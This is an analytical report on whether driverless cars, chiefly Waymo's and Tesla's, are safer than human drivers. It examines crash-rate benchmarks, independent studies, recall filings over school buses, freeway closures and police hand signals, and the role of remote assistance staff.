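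Waymo replied in its August list of lessons that improving a driver-assistance system leads to a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. Software that caused a major collision every 10,000 miles on average would do so 66 times as often as the average American driver, by Tesla's estimate. An owner could still drive 10,000 miles in a year without having to step in, and may well conclude that the car is ready to drive alone. No single owner drives enough to tell a system that is nearly good enough from one that is far from it.

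Waymo argues that a driverless car needs safeguards that a supervised one doesn't, because no human is there as backup. It uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, and it calls its independent path-checking layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since Tesla's cars cost less to equip. California's new rules require a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one. Even if the car made no dangerous errors in 50,000 miles, that would show only that such errors occur less than about once per 17,000 miles, so the safety case has to supply most of the evidence.

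Tesla could test its argument with its small driverless robotaxi fleet, which had covered nearly 2 million miles by September. For each type of mistake those cars make, Tesla could check whether it had already flagged that type in data from its supervised fleet. If it had flagged nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that supervised miles expose rare situations. If many were new to Tesla after 12 billion miles, the supervised fleet has probably been driving past hazards without recording them.

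## Crash rates of driverless fleets

A driverless car has no attentive owner to correct the software's errors, so its crashes per mile come much closer to measuring how safely the system itself drives. Waymo has by far the longest driverless record. On its safety data page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

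| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation that uses the crash counts implied by Waymo's numbers and treats the human crash rates as exact.

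The bottom row is based on only three Waymo crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, two of which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites. Over the 7.1 million miles covered in one, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Over the 56.7 million miles covered in the other, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

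### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark divides the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would make Waymo's cars look worse by comparison. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

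Waymo uses records from the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use, without freeways. It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive:

benchmark = Σ w(c) × b(c)

where w(c) is the share of Waymo's miles in area c and b(c) is the human crash rate there. For example, suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and one per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is two. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.5. The same adjustment isn't possible for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

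Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies have to report even minor ones to the federal government. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably favours human drivers in the comparison.

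The choice of outcome matters because many of the reported collisions are trivial. In 41% of Waymo's collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police records of human drivers' crashes would be unfair to Waymo, because people are less likely to report minor crashes. Crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags are a better basis for comparison, since they are more serious and less likely to go unreported.

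### Checks from outside the company

In January, Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity centre, said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of automated vehicle safety; Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Anyone can download Waymo's list of crashes, with the federal report numbers, and the miles driven in each city.

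Six months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate.

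The mileage figures still came from Waymo, but the company would have to have overstated them more than threefold to account for the whole difference. California now collects mileage reports that could expose an error of that size.

A more serious weakness is that companies write the descriptions that the researchers read. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the same kind of text. In 26 of them, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven that way. At IIHS, 16% of the incidents that the team judged too minor to report had some sign of police involvement. Even under the harsh assumption that the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless incidents belonged in the count, the reduction would still be about 44%, down from 68%.

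The IIHS results also show how much Waymo's measured safety advantage depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense streets, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo reports an injury crash rate 90% below its own benchmark, but the same rate would be only 47% below the IIHS benchmark.

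Comparisons based on insurance claims don't depend on who reports which crashes to the police. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles produced 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles in four cities. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo collaborated on this work, so although it doesn't rely on the federal crash reports, it isn't independent of the company.

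### Empty cars and remote staff

Waymo's cars drive around half of their California mileage without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Koopman told Zipper that he would therefore expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as regular taxis. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its car or not, and that airbags fire in empty cars too. The similar reduction in airbag crashes is a good sign that empty cars don't explain most of the result.

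Jang compared 167 crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty automated car, 44% of those with an occupied automated car and 66% of those with a human driver. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity. Based on Jang's figures, Waymo's injury crashes might be about 1.6 times as frequent if its cars always carried someone. The table applies this rough factor to Waymo's published rate.

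| Assumption | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Every Waymo car occupied | About 72% |
| Both changes | About 59% |

Trips with passengers may follow different routes at different hours, so the lower two rows are only approximate.

The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it uses this benchmark to measure how its cars affect current road safety. It also compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can crash less often than people and still not be safe.

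Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its cars safe without disclosing how much "human babysitting" they get from remote staff. Zipper describes these workers as backup drivers who occasionally take the controls. Waymo says they give its cars information in uncommon situations, and that an outside audit by the German firm TÜV SÜD found the programme in line with best practice.

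The crash record therefore covers the car and its remote staff together. It can be used to judge the risk of the whole service, as long as the staffing stays the same, but it doesn't isolate how well the model generalizes. If a car stops short of a burning vehicle and a remote worker advises it to turn around, no crash occurs, but the model hasn't handled the scene alone. Remote help can't explain good reactions in emergencies that last a second or two, but many rare situations leave the car time to ask for help. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often its cars ask for help in unfamiliar scenes and what they would have done without an answer.

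### Deaths

By January 2026, Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles. In one, according to AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a third vehicle then killed the rider.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by the deaths and got one death per 63.5 million miles, which is worse than the American average of about one per 80 million. But the two rates are mismatched in the same way as counts of crashes and crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved.

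The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. In the cities where Waymo operated, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles, so Waymo's two is slightly better than average. But two crashes are too few for either calculation to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Its true rate could be between 0.1 and 2.6 times the human rate.

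Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough, and doesn't publish a separate death rate. If the number of fatal crashes stayed at two, it would take about 330 million miles to show a rate below that IIHS figure, and each further one would raise the distance. Koopman expects a clear answer at around 2 billion miles.

Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software wouldn't repeat those human mistakes, but simulating human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

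### What the average includes about rare situations

A fleet's crash rate includes crashes in rare situations, weighted by how often those situations occur, so it sets a rough upper limit on the harm they cause. Waymo's researchers found one unusual mile in 3,100 when they built their dataset of rare scenes. At that rate, the fleet has been through about 87,500 unusual situations. It had about 183 injury crashes in total, so even if all of them happened in unusual situations, only one such situation in 478 led to an injury. For serious injuries, the figure is one in 29,000. A system that consistently failed outside its training data could hardly have had injury rates this low.

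The ceiling doesn't show that Waymo handles rare situations better than people do, because the improvement could come almost entirely from ordinary traffic. Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes by type suggests that much of it does.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
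| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Intersections account for 46% of the injury crashes avoided. Jang found a similar pattern across all the companies that file federal reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half that of human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were also much less common. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Automated cars can avoid many of these crashes by monitoring every direction, keeping to the speed limit and removing the risk of a drunk driver, none of which requires the ability to interpret unusual objects.

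An automated car can reduce injury crashes overall and still be more dangerous than human drivers in rare situations. Suppose 5% of human drivers' injury crashes happen in rare situations, and an automated car's injury crash rate is three times theirs in those situations but 97% lower everywhere else. Its overall reduction in injury crashes would be 82%, the same as Waymo's. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars actually perform this way, but the published rate isn't enough to rule it out.

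Liu told Zipper that about 95% of disengagements and accidents with automated vehicles happen in situations that are routine for a human driver, so situations that are rare for people may also be the wrong ones to worry about.

Dangerous behaviour that hurts no one doesn't appear in injury crash rates. Suppose the fleet meets some type of scene once every 10 million miles, behaves dangerously every time, and injures someone in one case out of 50. Over 271 million miles, it would have met the scene about 27 times and caused about 0.5 injury crashes on average, too few to notice among 183 injury crashes. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses often enough to prompt a recall, while their injury rates remained low.

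Waymo's record in different cities is encouraging for the claim about transfer. The human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, but Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities. None of these cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't include evidence of how the cars would drive in it.

Insurers have a standard way of dealing with a move to new conditions, called credibility weighting:

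estimated rate = Z × new record + (1 − Z) × old record

Z starts near zero and rises towards one as local experience accumulates. How fast it should rise depends on how different the new city is, which is hardest to judge before the cars have driven there.

Liu and Koopman also object to pooling crashes from many software versions, and Koopman suggests that companies restart their mileage count after each major update. Waymo answers that splitting the data would reduce its statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it tests each release separately. Its cars covered about 100 million of their miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a new release reaches 10 million miles in under three weeks. If it had seven injury crashes by then, in line with the overall rate, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that the release's rate was at least 60% below the human one. Human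 drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so having none would be very weak evidence that the release causes fewer of them.

### Tesla's much shorter record

In July 2026, Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" in its driverless robotaxis. They had driven 380,000 miles without supervision, according to Electrek. Tesla didn't define "notable", so the count could exclude minor collisions, or only collisions Tesla considers someone else's fault.

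Even if the word covers every crash, the record is too short to show much. The formula for failure-free miles gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of one event per 127,000 miles, or 7.9 per million, when there are none in 380,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla started its service, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. An average driver there would have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash, and a 94% chance of avoiding a crash with serious injuries. Over the nearly 2 million miles the fleet had driven by September, average Austin drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes, which is enough for a useful comparison if Tesla publishes the details.

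From mid-June to mid-December 2025, when Tesla's robotaxis still carried safety monitors, the company reported nine crashes to federal regulators. AGI Friday, a newsletter that calls itself sceptical of Tesla, lists the few details the filings disclose. In four cases the robotaxi was moving at 2 mph or less, and in two it hit a fixed object. Two crashes caused minor injuries. According to the newsletter, Tesla was the only one of roughly ten companies to redact the other details as confidential, including the descriptions that would help to show who was at fault.

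The mileage for those months is uncertain too. A crowdsourced tracker estimates about 456,000 miles in Austin, some of them with a driver at the wheel. That means at least one crash per 51,000 miles. The IIHS sample contains 372 driverless Waymo crashes of any severity in 50 million miles, or about one per 134,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Federal rules had stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts by the time Tesla filed, which lowers Tesla's count, but its nine crashes include one in a parking lot, which IIHS would have excluded. With so few crashes, chance could also have doubled or halved Tesla's rate. Still, these reports give no evidence that Tesla was matching Waymo's record.

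Neither Tesla nor any other company can cite that crash record as evidence of its own cars' safety just because it uses a similar kind of model. Two companies could start from the same foundation model and still train it on different driving data, compress it differently, connect it to different sensors and add different safeguards. Each of these choices changes how much harm to expect in a given scenario, and the choice of roads changes how often that scenario occurs.

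Two driverless fleets can differ widely even in the same city. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless cars in San Francisco alongside Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged 37% of Cruise's driverless crashes serious enough that someone might report them to the police, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Cruise published no usable mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate its crash rate. They warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to places where Waymo has yet to operate. IIHS's president, David Harkey, also qualified the finding in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calling Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

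### Which parts of the car deserve the credit

Crash rates measure the whole vehicle, so none of these studies can show how much of the result comes from Waymo's foundation model. In its ten lessons, Waymo credits several parts, including the path-checking layer. Lidar measures shapes to the millimetre, radar tracks speeds through rain and fog, and detailed maps record the expected surroundings, leaving more computing power for whatever has changed. The company says that replacing many small models with a few large ones lets it benefit from more data and computing.

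Limits on where driverless cars operate probably explain less of their advantage over human drivers than people often suppose. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and covers the same neighbourhoods as its cars, so the human drivers benefit from the slower streets too. The limits still reduce the absolute risk and keep the cars out of conditions where nobody knows how they would compare with humans.

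Early crash data suggest that careful driving with good sensors can greatly reduce crashes without a foundation model's broad knowledge of the world. Teoh and Kidd found in 2017, before vision-language models could guide a car, that the crash rate of Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, was 64% lower than that of human drivers. Trained test drivers supervised many of those miles, however, so the figure doesn't describe the software alone. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has also hardly changed, from 80% at 7.1 million miles to 82% now, although the company expanded to new places and revised its methods over that period.

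This is roughly what to expect if the VLM's broad knowledge matters mainly in rare scenes. Such scenes contribute little to the average, so the VLM could help enormously in them, or hardly at all, without changing the average much.

Measuring how much each part of the system contributes to safety would take an experiment. Waymo could replay a large, independently chosen set of rare scenes in closed-loop simulation, first with the complete system and then without the VLM, the lidar, the maps or the path-checking layer. It would also have to remove them in combination, because one safeguard can prevent crashes that another would have prevented anyway. In a hypothetical set of 100 dangerous situations, the car might crash in all 100 with neither the VLM nor the checking layer, in 10 with only one of them, and in one with both. Removing either one from the complete system would then add nine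 crashes. Those two effects add up to 18 crashes, although the VLM and the checking layer together prevent 99.

A fair simulated test would also retrain the model for each set of sensors. A model trained with lidar may drive badly when engineers switch the lidar off, even if the same model trained on cameras alone would have driven acceptably. Retraining is expensive, but Waymo can easily afford it.

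Each time the checking layer rejects a path, Waymo could record what the driving model proposed and simulate what would have happened. The number of rejections per million miles that prevented a crash would show how much the service depends on that layer. A similar log of when the VLM's signal changed the car's route would be the most direct evidence yet of what the VLM's broad knowledge contributes in traffic.

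## Recalls and incidents: which rare situations still defeat deployed systems

Recall filings are among the best public records of what Waymo's cars still get wrong, because in them the company describes the behaviour, dates the events and explains what it changed. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update. Recalls can also cover errors that don't affect crash rates, such as driving through a coned-off freeway lane without hitting anyone.

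Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls over how its cars drive. They concerned familiar situations: school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police officers directing traffic.

### School buses

Other drivers generally have to stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses but set off again too early. According to NHTSA, a car in Atlanta stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation on October 17.

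Waymo explained the fault in its December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a release dated August 20, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

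Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers traced the cause in October, when they investigated why the cars were passing more school buses, and the company finished installing a fix on November 17. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Waymo's tests before the August release evidently missed the problem, which came from a change to a general prediction method rather than to the rules for school buses.

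Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

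On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA did not give the total, and opening a query does not mean it has found that the fix failed.

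Waymo replies that it has received no citations over school buses since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but somebody has to see a violation and write it up, and the first case that Waymo's own monitoring found did not lead to a citation. Schools also close for the summer, so the cars had fewer chances to commit these violations for part of that period.

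That "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and the completion of the fix, at the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October 2025. Over the following year it drove roughly ten times as far, if the pace of early 2026 continued. If 40% of the incidents came before the fix and 60% after it, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 85%. The true split could be much worse, and miles are a poor measure in any case, because what matters is how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed.

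### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in Phoenix in April 2026. The table combines the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with two press reports of a second recall, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
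|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, filed a recall and updated the software in June |
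| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall |

Waymo said that its June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. The company also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed from June 25.

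Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame in early November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Rivers' account dates this to November 5, the day before another Waymo met a rolling police roadblock, but it could be the event that the recall documents date to November 9. The November 9 entries are more worrying because they came three days after an update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes.

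Officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic to clear debris when a Waymo robotaxi edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars. It kept moving until officers closed the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, calling its cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". A week later, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

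Waymo filed the new recall on November 19. It reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn events and was still working on a remedy. Press reports give several vehicle counts because they describe different recalls. The June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human, according to Waymo's filing. Rivers puts the November recall at 4,488 vehicles, including the newer sixth generation.

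Of the 24 events in the table, 15 happened on three days. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to misread it too. In a line of human drivers, some would notice the cones. The mileage formulas assume that events are independent, but the seven entries from one day in May are closer to one failed test than to seven separate ones.

### An officer hidden from view

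Waymo's other recall of November 19 followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was obeying an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

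A person whom an officer has told to wait knows that the order still holds when a truck passes between them. Waymo's published design combines sensor readings over time, so its software retains some information about what the sensors detected earlier. But software can record that someone is probably still standing behind the truck without recording that the person gave an instruction. Waymo has not explained publicly which of these two pieces of information its software lost.

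This case is a good small test of generalization because it combines an officer, a raised hand and a passing vehicle, each of which is common in training data. The same problem could occur when an officer turns away, walks behind the car or hands over to a colleague. If the update made the software treat an instruction as in force until someone changes it, the software should perform better in all of those cases. If the update only added a delay before the car moves off, a longer obstruction could cause the same collision.

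### Known scenes and new variations

Waymo's filings don't use the categories of ISO 21448, so the categories in the next table are inferred from the behaviour the filings describe. The table includes the flooded roads in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

| Case | Area beforehand | Triggering condition | Likely functional insufficiency |
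|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | 3 (unknown, hazardous) until engineers found the fault | The software predicts that the car is blocking the bus | Specification: clearing the way outranked waiting |
| Flooded roads | Unclear, though flooding itself was known | Water on a faster road | The response, since the car had detected the water |
| Freeway closures, April | Unclear, though construction was known | Ramp closure signs | Performance: the car missed what the signs meant |
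| Freeway closures, May | 2 (known, hazardous) in broad terms | Cones, sometimes near another hazard | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Freeway closures, autumn | 2 | Closed lanes, some marked with cones | Recognition and response |
| Hidden officer | Probably 3 | Something blocks the view of the officer | Memory of the instruction, or its priority |

Whether a developer anticipated a situation depends on how finely it divides scenarios. Every developer had listed stopped school buses long before 2025, but probably none had listed a stopped school bus that the software classifies as blocked by its own car. Similarly, they had listed an officer directing traffic, but probably not an officer behind a truck. Waymo's research dataset has categories for flooded streets and people directing traffic, so its engineers had thought of both.

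NHTSA made a similar point in a 2026 letter, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". A scene that each driver rarely meets can be routine for a fleet. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving nearly four million miles a week. At a rate of one unusual mile in every 3,100, that is close to 180 unusual miles a day.

Most of these incidents therefore test whether a car that can handle a familiar kind of scene can also handle variations of it, and whether fixes extend to those variations. The cars sometimes failed, even though this is less demanding than handling something their makers never imagined. Most of the incidents provide little evidence about whether a foundation model can handle something that unfamiliar.

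Freeway closures offer the best evidence of how well repairs work. The measures Waymo took after Phoenix didn't prevent the Bay Area entries a month later, though these may have been a different problem, since missing a sign on a ramp is unlike driving between cones. The June update addressed recognition and priorities in general, a kind of repair that should carry over to related scenes, yet eleven more events followed. Under the earlier model of how far fixes transfer, either each repair fixed few related situations or some repairs didn't work. Nobody outside the company can tell which, or how many closures the updated cars avoided.

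Koopman draws a harsher conclusion in Phil and Junko's *Weekly News*, his newsletter with the journalist Junko Yoshida. They describe the June recall as Waymo's third failed quick fix, after those for flooded roads and school buses. In each case, they argue, the company announced an early solution, further incidents followed and a recall came later. The autumn events are worse for Waymo because they followed a formal recall remedy, not just a stopgap. Still, a fast partial fix can be the right first step if the company also keeps its cars away from the danger while it works on a better one. Waymo did that with its freeway restrictions in April and May. In hindsight, its mistake was lifting them before it had enough evidence that the repair worked.

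### Why the filings don't identify the faulty part

NHTSA's recall form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in both the school-bus filing and the June freeway filing, though it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form. Both times, it listed the component as the entire fifth-generation driving system.

Waymo attributed the May entries to its software ranking other hazards too highly "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. These faults need different repairs. Better recognition would not help if the car recognized the zone but entered anyway to get around something else, while a change to the ranking would help only if the software had recognized the zone in the first place.

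The school-bus account is more specific. The August change to prediction probably affected the world decoder. But the filing doesn't specify whether the feature for priority vehicles was hand-written, learned, or both, and it doesn't mention the separate layer that checks each path against traffic laws. Driving past an extended stop arm is illegal, so that layer either lacked the rule, allowed the path for the same mistaken reason, or failed in some other way.

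The recall filings, like crash rates, cover the complete vehicle, so they support neither critics who blame the foundation model nor supporters who blame the older rules around it. For someone deciding whether the car is safe enough, it matters more that the vehicle mishandled these scenes despite every safeguard.

These cases also suggest that recognition may be only part of the problem. The school-bus software stopped for the bus and the flood software detected the water, but each time the car then did the wrong thing. Broad training on pictures and text should help a great deal in recognizing a burning car or a flooded lane. It may help less in deciding which of two sensible aims comes first, such as keeping out of a bus's way or waiting for children to cross. A developer that tests only whether its model can describe a rare scene would miss this kind of fault.

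### People on the other end of the line

Remote staff answer the queries a driverless car sends when its software can't confidently choose what to do. Koopman argues that this is how robotaxis really handle edge cases. He believes companies have found too many unusual situations to train for, so they let the computer do most of the driving and rely on human common sense for the rest. He thinks robotaxis would not be viable outside tightly limited conditions without this remote help.

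Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or too scarce in it, however common it is on the road. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction work. The definition is useful because it stops a company from excusing a mistake by calling the situation rare. But Koopman also holds that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, which goes too far because it rules out failures in situations the car had plenty of training for. The school-bus fault, for example, seems to come more from badly ranked priorities than from too few pictures of school buses.

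Koopman writes that four things have to go right for remote help to work. The car has to detect that it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes. The assistant has to understand the scene, perhaps including a sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. The company has to keep assistants' own mistakes rare, because the car often can't detect them.

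An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 passed the first of these tests but failed the last. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students on an undivided road. Three human drivers passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", though the bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo then passed the bus, and the driver behind it followed.

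This happened about two months after Waymo had completed its fix, and the fault was new. The car stayed stopped at first, and it might have waited until the bus was ready to leave if the remote assistant hadn't given the wrong answer. Koopman says it is unreasonable to expect a car to catch an assistant's mistake about the colour of a traffic light, but in this case waiting for the stop arms to fold would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. A rule against passing a suspected school bus on the basis of a single remote "No" would have prevented the violation.

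Most of such a system's failures could come from cars that don't ask for help. To use invented numbers, suppose a fleet meets 1,000 difficult scenes and its cars ask for help in 900 of them. If assistants answer 1% of the questions wrongly, nine scenes go badly. If the cars mishandle 20% of the other 100 scenes, another 20 go badly. Even perfect assistants would prevent only nine of those 29 failures.

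Remote assistance is harder on the freeways Waymo has just left than on city streets, because the cars are moving faster. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so an assistant can help on a freeway only if the car has already slowed down or stopped. That may be one reason Waymo's June update had cars reduce speed when they might be in a construction zone.

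A city-wide emergency can overwhelm the people who assist self-driving cars remotely. In December 2025, a large power outage in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that a surge in these requests had delayed the answers. The failure came from the number of lights out at once, since the cars already had a set response to a single dark light.

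If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight assistants are busy at any moment. If an outage makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs 100. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those caused by hurricanes and earthquakes that they have yet to experience. Companies can't solve the problem by having cars stop asking, since that would bring back the risk of overconfidence. A developer could instead show that its cars handle dark traffic lights reliably without confirmation, which is a measurable claim about generalization.

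### How much the incidents should count

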